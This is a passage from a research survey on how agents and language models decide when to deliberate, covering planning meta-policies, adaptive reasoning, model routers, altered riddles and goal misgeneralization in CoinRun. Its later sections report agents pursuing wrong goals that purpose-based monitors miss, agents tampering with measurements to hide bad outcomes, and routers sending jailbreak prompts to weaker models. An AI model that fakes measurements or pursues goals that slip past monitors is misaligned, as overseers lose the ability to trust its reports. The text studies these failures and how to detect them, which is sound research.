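|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 (medium) | 44% |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 (medium) | 24% |
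| Fetch | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 (long) | 77% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 (long) | 51% |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 (short) | 20% |

The meta-policy did best in every environment, by a wide margin in Box Push and Fetch. However, Labiosa and Hanna did not compare it with a simple uncertainty threshold or with an agent that chose at random between fast moves and planning. In *ReDAct*, where a small language model could call a large one, calling it at random times produced most of the benefit. Some of the meta-policy's improvement may also come from using both methods, regardless of when it plans.

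They then removed one input at a time and retrained the meta-policy. Most of the difference in the averages comes from Box Push, so the last column gives the average without it.

| Input removed | Average return | Box Push | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −24.1 | −24.3 | −24.1 |
| Distance to goal | −25.7 | −20.9 | −26.9 |
| Previous choice | −27.0 | −36.3 | −24.6 |
| Uncertainty | −36.8 | −73.9 | −27.6 |
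| History | −43.5 | −110.7 | −26.8 |

In Box Push, history mattered most, probably because it shows whether the agent is making progress. In the other four environments, removing the uncertainty score hurt slightly more than removing history, but neither did much harm. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that history and distance together can partly replace the uncertainty score, since an agent that gets no closer to its goal probably has a poor policy.

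The uncertainty score is also cruder than the term "ensemble disagreement" implies. In Fetch and Navigation, it is the variance between the networks' proposed movements, which measures disagreement. In the other three environments, it is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction, which is also high when all four agree that two moves are equally good.

### Unfamiliar to the policy, familiar to the trigger

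Labiosa and Hanna withheld the raw state of the environment, such as the layout of a maze, from the meta-policy, partly to keep it from having the same trouble with unfamiliar layouts as the fast policy. With the layout, the meta-policy might also learn that the fast policy fails there and keep planning after the fast policy had improved. An uncertainty score could in principle mean the same thing on any layout, and it changes as the fast policy learns.

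The experiment doesn't test whether the score remains valid on layouts that are new to both policies. Half the tasks were unfamiliar to the fast policy, but the meta-policy seems to have trained on all 20, and neither the paper nor its appendix describes any tasks held back for testing it. The result therefore shows only that a trigger can learn to recognise when another policy can't handle a task, after training on the tasks where that policy fails.

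Withholding the layout from the meta-policy may not have prevented it from memorising tasks. Outside Maze, each task had a single start and goal, so the distance and uncertainty at the first step could have been enough to identify the task. A stronger test would train the meta-policy on, say, 15 of the 20 tasks and test it on the other five.

The planner also had the unusual advantage of a perfect model on every task. In a truly new environment, the model might also be wrong, and the agent would then have to judge whether planning was better than its default. Labiosa and Hanna suggest learned, imperfect models as a next step.

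Further experiments show that the meta-policy adapts closely to its training conditions. As the penalty for planning increased, it planned less often, even on some tasks where the fast policy performed poorly. Adding a little randomness to the agent's movements raised the share of fast decisions from about 45% to 70%, mainly because long plans went wrong before the agent could reconsider them. When the fast policy had already trained on all 20 tasks, the meta-policy learned never to plan. This was the best strategy for those tasks, but the training included no cases where high uncertainty was a reason to plan, so there is little reason to expect this meta-policy to plan on a new task.

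### When the fast policy changes

In the last experiment, the fast policy kept learning alongside the meta-policy. Whenever the agent planned, it stored the planner's actions, and the four networks regularly trained on this store. At first the agent planned often on tasks the fast policy could not handle, so the store gained examples of the skills the policy lacked. As the policy learned from them, its uncertainty fell and the agent planned less, until it stopped planning altogether. Labiosa and Hanna ran this experiment only in Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, because it needed much longer training, and found the same pattern in all three. Soar's chunking has a similar effect, since it turns the result of deliberation into a rule that prevents the next impasse.

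Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether the meta-policy could also adapt if the fast policy got worse, which could happen if a network was too small to hold everything it needed or if new training erased old skills. The meta-policy would have to start planning again after a long period in which acting fast had always been best, and it could do so only if the uncertainty score rose or progress slowed. The score might not rise, because all four networks train on the same store of recent examples. If they lost the same skill together, they could still agree on the wrong move.

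## Language models that choose when to reason at length

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its learned default is to answer a question immediately, but it can first write out its reasoning, which may run to thousands of tokens. Deliberation here means writing out this reasoning, writing a plan for an agent's next few actions, or calling a larger model. Labiosa and Hanna's agent used separate networks to act and to decide when to plan, but a single language model can produce the default response, deliberate, and decide when to deliberate.

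Some designers train the model to decide whether to reason. Others use a *router*, a separate program that reads the question and picks a model before any model answers. In a *cascade*, a small model answers first, and the system escalates to a larger one if a check on that answer fails. The cascade can inspect an actual answer, but it has to run the small model on every question. If the small model uses 1 unit of compute per question, the large one uses 10, and 30% of questions go to the large one, a router uses 3.7 units per question on average and a cascade uses 4, plus the compute for the check.

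### Training a model to decide for itself

In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that reasoned at length about everything. They first trained it to imitate two other models on the same questions, one that reasons at length and one that answers briefly. Each training example began with a marker for the long or short style, so the first token the trained model writes determines which style it uses.

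The model then practised on about 40,000 maths problems and received a reward for each answer:

- 1 for a correct short answer
- 1 − γ for a correct long answer
- −1 for a wrong answer

Here γ is the length penalty, a number between 0 and 1. It is the same for every long answer, however long. If p(short) and p(long) are the model's chances of being right in each style, long reasoning earns more on average when

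p(short) < p(long) × (1 − γ/2)

Suppose γ is 0.2 and long reasoning would be right 90% of the time. The model should reason at length if its short answer would be right less than 81% of the time. If neither style can solve the problem, both earn −1, so the reward favors neither.

A standard training algorithm failed to teach a model when to reason at length. It averaged the training signal over every token in a response, so the opening marker, which selects the long or short style, had about a tenth as much influence in a 5,000-token answer as in a 500-token one. Within 120 updates, the model had almost stopped using the long style. Fang and colleagues fixed this by giving the marker the same weight regardless of the answer's length.

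| Maths test | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, Thinkless | Average tokens, original model | Average tokens, Thinkless | Problems on which Thinkless reasoned at length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 28.0% | 27.3% | 18,063 | 7,099 | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 86.1% | 81.8% | 5,675 | 2,555 | 52% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8% | 94.6% | 3,029 | 1,144 | 26% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 83.5% | 84.2% | 1,919 | 624 | 13% |

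The model reasoned more often on harder tests. But on AIME it reasoned at length about every problem, so the 61% saving there came entirely from shorter reasoning, not from choosing when to reason. MATH-500 also showed a saving, but accuracy also fell by about four points.

Other methods have produced similar savings. According to *Learning When to Think* (2026), AdaptThink and AutoThink each roughly halved response length on the same small model without reducing accuracy. With all these methods, the model may end up using only one response style, because a style with a slight advantage gets more practice, which increases its advantage. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports a model that skipped reasoning on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 problems and reasoned more often on AIME.

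*Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) trains a model to choose when to reason by comparing its own accuracy on each question with and without reasoning. A designer can then adjust the threshold. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 increased the number of brief answers from 62 to 155 out of 500 problems and reduced overall accuracy from 83.8% to 82.2%. The method uses maths as a proxy for other subjects because a program can check the answers exactly.

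*Ada-RS* (2026) goes beyond maths, training Qwen3-8B to decide when to reason before calling software tools. The model reasoned roughly half the time when trained to imitate examples, and every time when trained on pairs of better and worse responses. Selecting the training examples with a reward for efficiency greatly reduced its reasoning while maintaining its accuracy.

### Learning when to make a plan

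An agent faces this choice at every step. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied it in Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft. At each step their agent writes either an action alone or a new plan followed by an action, and it keeps the latest plan in view until it writes another. They define the benefit of planning as

benefit = E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)]

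where V is the total reward the agent can expect under a plan. The agent should plan when this benefit exceeds the combined cost of tokens, delay and instability. Instability is an addition to the usual value of computation: an agent that replans too often can switch back and forth between goals and finish none of them.

The agent doesn't calculate this benefit. It learns by trial and error to maximise

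E[Σ δᵗ × (reward(t) − d(t) × token cost(t))]

Here d(t) is 1 if the agent plans at step t and 0 otherwise, and δ makes later steps count for less. Instability has no term of its own because it already lowers the game reward. Delay is not penalized because Crafter does not advance while the agent plans.

A model told to plan only when necessary tended to plan at every step or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore had Llama-3.1-8B imitate 1,024 games played by Llama-3.3-70B. In each game, the larger model planned at a fixed interval of between two and 12 steps. The smaller model could learn from these games how to plan but not when a plan was needed, so it had to learn the timing from reward.

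The trained 8B model scored 0.387 in Crafter, against 0.379 for the untrained 70B model, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of good timing from the effect of practice at the game. The model beat an 8B model trained to act without plans, which shows that planning helped. But none of the four trained versions compared planned on a fixed schedule, so the value of choosing when to plan remains unclear. The reinforcement learning also took place only in Crafter, and more varied settings remain for future work.

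### Routers and cascades

A router has to predict how well a model will do without seeing its answer. Ong and colleagues' *RouteLLM* (2024) learns this from people's preferences. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), its training data combine 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, with 120,000 synthetic examples. The router is trained to assign high probability to the recorded preferences. For each new question, it estimates the probability that a strong model would beat a weak one and calls the strong model if that probability exceeds a threshold. There is no length penalty, so the threshold alone controls spending.

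A router may have too little information about the models it chooses between. Fang and colleagues tested a separate 7B model that estimated each problem's difficulty and chose between a reasoning model and an ordinary one. On AIME, it sent only 47% of problems to the reasoning model, and accuracy was 16.7%, compared with 27.3% for Thinkless. On the easier GSM8K, the router used long reasoning on only 2% of problems, and its accuracy of 85.9% was slightly higher than Thinkless's.

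Larger comparisons are discouraging. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, found that most routing methods performed about equally well, and that several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that no router beat always using the best single model on tasks outside the routers' training when cost was ignored. To beat the best model, a router must find questions that this model gets wrong and a weaker one gets right, and some of the weaker model's correct answers may be luck.

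*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes a router that learned to send nearly every question to the smallest model, which was the right choice for 79% of its familiar test questions. It scored 7.9 points below a perfect router on the familiar test set. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, it scored 39.2%, while a perfect router would have scored about 83%. The router's choice of model no longer depended on the question, but this greatly reduced accuracy only when the questions changed. The 83% figure may be somewhat high, since it counts any question that at least one model answered correctly, even by guessing.

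A router can also fail to account for the stakes of a prompt. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) cites a test of routers trained on preferences. They sent some jailbreak attempts, prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training, to weaker and less safe models, perhaps because the prompts looked easy to answer.

A cascade can use existing models and needs only a check and a threshold, which a designer can tune on labelled questions to minimise

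total loss = (errors left × loss per error) + (escalations × cost per call)

Suppose a small model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and a large model gets them all right. A strict check sends 40 questions to the large model and catches 18 of the errors, while a lenient check sends 20 and catches 14. If each uncaught error loses 10 points and each call to the large model loses 1, the strict check loses 60 points and the lenient one loses 80. If each uncaught error loses only 4 points, the lenient check is better because it loses 44 points and the strict one loses 48. SOFAI, which pairs an ordinary language model with a reasoning model, is a cascade that uses a test program as its check.

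### Effort settings in current products

The leading AI companies now combine a setting chosen by the user with the model's own decision about when to reason. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max. Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium. Adaptive thinking is always on in both, but at lower levels Claude can skip reasoning on simple problems. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and advises developers to test the levels on their own tasks.

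The wording of a request can also affect whether a model reasons at length. Anthropic explains in *adaptive thinking*, a guide to earlier Claude models, that adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message discourages reasoning, and warns that the effect can depend on the exact phrase.

OpenAI offers up to seven reasoning levels, from none to max, though GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept "none". Within a level, its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Some also have a "pro" mode that does more work on each request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for the Gemini 3 models, which by default adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request. The default level is medium for Gemini 3.8 Flash and high for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

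These guides explain how to change the effort but not how the companies trained the models to judge complexity. They don't disclose any length penalties, describe the training problems, or report how often a model skips reasoning that would have corrected its answer. Outside researchers can count the reasoning tokens, but OpenAI hides the reasoning itself and the other two companies offer summaries.

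### Needless reasoning on easy questions

Many models deliberate when they don't need to. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on simple questions from 72 domains and on harder reasoning tasks. Reasoning models often used hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions with no gain in accuracy. No model did well at both keeping its reasoning short on the simple questions and reasoning enough on the harder tasks.

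Training on hard problems may cause some of this. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) examined problems that a model already solved on every attempt. The training algorithm compares attempts at the same problem, so these problems provided no training signal, yet the model's answers to them grew longer. The paper attributes this growth to habits that help on hard problems spreading to easy ones.

### Do models think longer about unfamiliar problems?

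A new problem can be hard without resembling the hard problems in training. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes, whose difficulty they could measure exactly by counting the steps A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve them. They trained a network of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, all generated by one method, together with written traces of the A* search.

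On new mazes of the same kind, the network found a valid path 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when the maze was harder. On mazes built by a sufficiently different method, trace length was no longer related to difficulty. The network solved five of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of the easiest of these it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens without finding a path.

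Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of reasoning reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it needs. Their network shows that this can happen, but it was trained to imitate search traces, not to balance length against accuracy. It is also far smaller than current models, which were trained on much more varied problems.

*DyCon* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It found that a model's internal activity encodes how much reasoning remains, and that this encoding stayed stable when GPQA, a set of science questions, was added to several sets of maths problems, so the signal isn't specific to maths. But GPQA is still an exam-style test, and a stable estimate of how long the model will reason may not be a good estimate of how long it should reason.

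More reasoning doesn't always help, even when a model detects that a question is difficult. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length mattered mainly on questions a model could solve some of the time. On the hardest questions, accuracy stayed low at every length. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models answered questions about what other people believe, and their errors clustered in extremely long responses, especially on the most complex test. Difficulty could have caused both the length and the errors.

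A length penalty tuned on familiar problems may be too strict for unfamiliar ones. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* that allowing models to reason for longer during training could keep improving their accuracy on unfamiliar problems after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off. A designer who looked only at familiar problems would see no benefit from the extra tokens and might remove them.

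### Familiar puzzles with changed answers

An altered puzzle tests whether a model notices that a remembered answer no longer applies. In one old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the day he leaves to Monday, which leaves nothing to explain. They made 30 such pairs of original and altered riddles and gave each riddle to nine models ten times, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

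The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles right. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if the riddle still contained a trick.

Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

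Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended reasoning, which would make this a test of learned defaults. But Google Cloud says developers cannot turn thinking off for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the smallest drop in accuracy. Reasoning might explain the small drop, but Google also lists thinking as on by default for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had one of the largest drops. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have reasoned very little because the riddles looked easy, or it may have reasoned and still given the memorized answer.

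Earlier tests suggest that reasoning helps but is not enough when familiar puzzles are changed. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants. Prompts that encouraged structured thinking improved the results without closing the gap. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), every model did better on 97 well-known puzzles than on trivial versions of them, and some wrong answers repeated the original solution almost exactly.

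Reasoning can even lead a model back to the memorized answer to a familiar problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit problem in which the rabbits, which normally multiply month by month, are permanently infertile. An ordinary model correctly answered that their number never changes. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth.

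## Confident errors that raise no signal

A language model that gives the old answer to an altered riddle usually answers as fluently as ever, so the error is hard to spot from the outside. Researchers can study confident errors more closely in game-playing agents, because they can change one detail of a game and watch what the agent does. Some agents stay just as skilled after such a change but pursue the wrong goal, one that matched the intended goal only during training. This is called *goal misgeneralization*.

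### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with an ordinary loss of competence. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles, kept losing points, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

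A trigger could easily detect the stuck agent from its lack of progress. For the agent with the bad partner, the only warning was its falling score. It kept moving purposefully, and if following was its only active response, there was no conflict between responses to detect either.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent was seeking some goal, or it was a "device" that followed a rule without one. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

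p_agent(path) > p_device(path)

They calculated these probabilities for sample paths in a small grid. A path to the goal's former position had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent, the same as a path to the goal's actual position. A path from a policy that had lost its competence had a 7% probability. A monitor that checked only whether behaviour looked purposeful would therefore miss the misdirected policy, although it would catch the incompetent one.

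Recent work suggests that agents often behave purposefully after a shift. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then let them choose between pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes they had never seen. Training had not required any consistent preference between such objects. Yet when the researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted, in 89.7% of held-out pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. These were small networks in simple mazes, but they did not become erratic in unfamiliar situations, and a trigger based on hesitation works only if they do.

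### Running past the coin

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on many different levels, but always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. Without training the agent further, they then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

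"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not favour either. Going right was apparently easier to learn.

The agent's success rate partly hides the error, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found in *CoinRun* that a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude policy of random moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.5%. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, their agent earned nearly the same reward as with a visible one.

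Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level, but a visible coin made no discernible difference. A trigger based on a drop in expected reward would therefore not have fired as the agent ran past the coin. In another test, they made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned different wrong goals. A monitor could in principle detect that disagreement, but only at the end of the level, after the agent had missed the coin.

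### When the agent asks for help

An agent that can't find the right goal on its own might still ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained a weak agent with the coin always on the right and an expert agent with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels in which the coin had been moved. Whenever its trigger for asking for help fired, the expert chose the action for that one step.

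Five of the triggers used the weak agent's action scores: the highest probability, the probability of the action it had chosen, the raw network output behind each of those, and the entropy. Two others used Deep SVDD, a method that learns to pack familiar observations into a small sphere and treats distance from its centre as a sign of novelty. One took the raw image as input, and the other took features from the second-to-last layer of the weak agent's network. Trinh and colleagues compared all of these with a baseline that asked at random, keeping the rate of asking equal. They also trained two asking rules directly on the test levels to find out how much better a trigger could be.

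| What decided when to ask | Trained on the test levels? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no help) | No | Worst |
| Five scores from the agent's actions | No | Better than no help, with no significant difference among the five |
| Deep SVDD on raw images | No | Barely better than the action scores |
| Deep SVDD on the agent's features | No | Clearly better than the action scores, about equal to random asking |
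| Chance | No | Significantly better than the action scores |
| Learned rule using raw images | Yes | Far better than all of the above |
| Learned rule using the agent's features | Yes | Far better than all of the above |

Agents always did better with help than without it, but none of the triggers that could be used in practice clearly beat asking at random. The action-based triggers fired mostly at the far right wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking did better because it brought in the expert before the agent could make the mistake. The Deep SVDD trigger that used the agent's features also asked throughout the level, but its requests were not correlated with the coin's appearance.

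Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores from the training levels. A threshold that would have fired on 20% of training steps also fired on very nearly 20% of steps in the new levels. Overall, the agent was about as confident after the coin moved as before, which is further evidence that it did not detect a problem.

### What the network leaves out

The two rules trained on the test levels help explain why the practical triggers failed. The rule that received raw images asked for help on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that received the weak agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without one. This second rule tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be, and let the expert handle the jump. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's internal state did not represent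 the coin at all.

Training gives a network no reason to keep a feature that doesn't affect its reward. In the original levels, the agent could earn full reward from the positions of ledges, monsters and the wall, so it could afford to discard the coin. Let φ(x) be the features that the network keeps from an observation x. Any score computed from them has the form

score(x) = g(φ(x))

Suppose two scenes both have a ledge two steps ahead and a distant wall, but only one has a coin on the ledge. If the network keeps only the ledge and the wall, its features φ are the same for both scenes, and so is any score g(φ) computed from them. Such scores include top-class probability, entropy and distance measured in the network's own features. Ensemble disagreement is also the same for both scenes if every member has discarded the coin. No threshold can separate the scenes, because their scores are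 equal. This failure differs from overconfidence far from the training data, since here the features that the network keeps look entirely familiar.

However, the evidence that information about the coin had disappeared from the network is indirect. The rule that received the agent's features could do well by asking at ledges, so it would have gained little from using a faint trace of the coin. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to detect from those features whether a coin is in view. Langosco and colleagues' results suggest that some trace of the coin may survive in similar agents. Their agent missed the coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one. When they mapped which pixels influenced the critic at the end of a level, the wall stood out "at least as much as the coin", which implies that the coin had some influence too.

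A trigger that receives the raw image avoids the problem in principle, but it must distinguish the relevant change from many irrelevant ones. Trinh and colleagues suggest that their raw-image detector did poorly because the coin occupies very few pixels, while backgrounds, ground colours and monsters vary much more.

### A wider test of yielding control

A larger benchmark supports part of this explanation. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when a novice agent should hand control to an expert and when it should take control back. The comparison covered 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. The novice had mastered its training tasks without an expert and then faced harder or altered ones.

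No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Methods based on the novice's action scores outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, so Deep SVDD's advantage in Trinh and colleagues' experiment was not general. Danesh and colleagues also trained asking rules directly on the test tasks. In 15 of the 19 environments, these rules did better when their input included raw observations than when they had only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. The researchers infer that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't learn easily usable information about when it needs help.

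Setting the triggers was difficult because neither the expert nor the test tasks were available during training. Danesh and colleagues therefore trained a weaker version of the novice on only a few tasks, had the real novice act as its expert, and chose the settings that worked best for this pair. Methods tuned this way had the highest score in 14 environments. Choosing the settings under real test conditions usually helped little, but training richer rules for when to ask the expert on the test tasks helped substantially in 10 environments. So the main weakness was the simplicity of the triggers, not their thresholds. However, most of the shifts in this benchmark made tasks harder instead of separating two goals, so it mainly tests whether an agent notices that it lacks skill.

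### Features that a network keeps but does not use

If a network represents a feature that doesn't affect its usual output, a second readout can still detect when that feature changes. For instance, the agent that followed the bad partner received its past reward as part of its input. A simple program that raised an alert whenever the reward turned negative would have caught the error after the first wrong sphere.

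The second readout can also come from inside the network. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of detecting *measurement tampering*, in which an AI agent makes the measurements look good to hide a bad outcome. The starting point was language models trained to predict the measurements, which would predict good readings whether the outcome was real or faked. A probe, a classifier trained to find evidence of tampering in such a model's internal activity, separated real successes from fake ones with an AUROC of 0.985 on one dataset and 0.961 on another. The model's internal activity evidently contained information that was missing from its predictions. Signs of tampering may still have helped the model predict the measurements, so the feature was not necessarily unused. The probe also depends on traces of failed tampering,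 which a more capable agent might not leave.

Large language models have learned from so much text that they may discard less than a CoinRun agent does. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point against fears of catastrophic goal misgeneralization. It discusses an agent that Langosco and colleagues rewarded for opening chests in levels where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the last chests. The paper argues that any current language model could explain why this is a mistake, that many known examples depend on very simple systems, and that none is nearly severe enough to cause a catastrophe.

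A model that can explain a mistake may still make it, but a designer could ask such a model to check its own plan and use the answer as a trigger for deliberation. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples in which it asked for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When they asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer, 8, only after the user had told it. The model could add, but it had learned the goal of asking at least one question first.

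There is little evidence on detecting confident errors in current language-model agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that training on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, and that a small error in the learned goal can affect many actions before anyone detects it. One possible remedy is a process reward model, which grades each step of an agent's reasoning, but each step may be sound even when the objective is wrong. The survey notes that the evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

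### More varied training

The most direct remedy is to include training situations in which the intended goal and its substitute require different actions. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the error. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then collected coins wherever they appeared.

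Other games need a larger share of levels that separate the two goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three grid games with different shares of these levels. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed a share of about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third.

Their explanation is that rare failures hardly affect an average. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1 and that one training level in 100 separates the goals. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so if training stops within 0.02 of the best possible result, it can stop with the wrong goal in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the worst *regret* instead. For policy π on level θ, this is

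regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary looks for levels with high regret and adds them to the training. If an agent ignores a piece of cheese whenever it is outside the usual corner, those levels have high regret, so the agent gets more of them. The researchers proved that a policy within 0.02 of the best achievable worst-case regret would also be within 0.02 of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

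In practice, regret-based training usually needed fewer levels that separated the goals. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the versions worked when 1% of levels separated them. The most advanced version worked in every game even when only one level in 100,000 did, but it calculated the best possible return exactly, by solving each level. A more practical version used the best return the agent had ever achieved on a level. In the game of keys and chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, so this method underestimated its regret, and the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training.

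These methods assume that designers can create the separating levels and reward the right behaviour in them. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, and no one can list them all. For example, a scheduling assistant trained before the pandemic might have learned to book restaurants instead of whatever its user preferred. Varied training removes the errors it covers but does not provide a trigger for deliberation in the remaining cases.

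Retraining after someone discovers an error may also leave the old goal partly in place. Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one object and then on another. The agents kept preferences from the first stage, even for features that were irrelevant in the second. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the new features.

### Ensembles that learn to disagree

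An ensemble can provide a warning if its members learn different goals, but ordinary training tends to give them the same one. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that standard training used only the simplest feature that predicted the answer. Its method, D-BAT, trains the members to agree on the training data but disagree on new, unlabelled data. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee and colleagues, describes DivDis, which also learns several hypotheses that fit the training data, then uses a few labelled cases from the new setting to choose one. If a coin were in the middle of a level, one member of such an ensemble could predict reward at the coin and another at the wall, and their disagreement could serve as a warning.

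How much the members should disagree depends on how often the two features give different answers in the new setting. DivDis works best when this happens in half of the new cases, and D-BAT when it happens in all of them. Daniels and colleagues' method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), lets the designer set a minimum rate. It finds the new cases on which the members already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently on those cases only.

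On six datasets where the features matched perfectly in training, ACE with a minimum of 10% was the best method when the features separated in 10% of new cases. ACE with a minimum of 50% was the best when they separated in at least half of new cases, but it did poorly at lower rates. Another test used photographs of land and water birds, where the background usually matched the bird. On the worst combination of bird and background, accuracy was 51.1% for ordinary training, 70.9% for ACE with the higher minimum, 67.7% for DivDis and 33.1% for D-BAT.

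These classifiers need examples from the new setting before they can learn to disagree about it. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) criticises an existing method for this requirement and for its heavy computation. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found that such methods are highly sensitive to the data they receive. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers can also meet the training objective by disagreeing about something irrelevant, which in CoinRun might be the colour of the background. The trigger would then raise false alarms and still miss the coin.

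### Choosing between two possible goals

Armstrong and colleagues applied ACE to CoinRun itself. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then look at an image typical of each and pick the correct function, which takes a single bit of feedback. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

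The ACE agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. A version that received no human feedback and pursued the average of both goals got it in 65.4%. The 100,000 extra training steps probably explain little of the improvement, since the standard agent trained for 200 million. The ACE agent also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall. Some of its failures may have been due to monsters rather than the wrong goal. The result comes from one game and a proprietary algorithm, and some of the researchers work for Aligned AI, the company developing it.

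The ACE agent also did not have to detect that anything had changed, because the researchers moved it to the new levels, had it collect images there and started the search for alternative goals themselves.

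## Whether the trigger is another learned default

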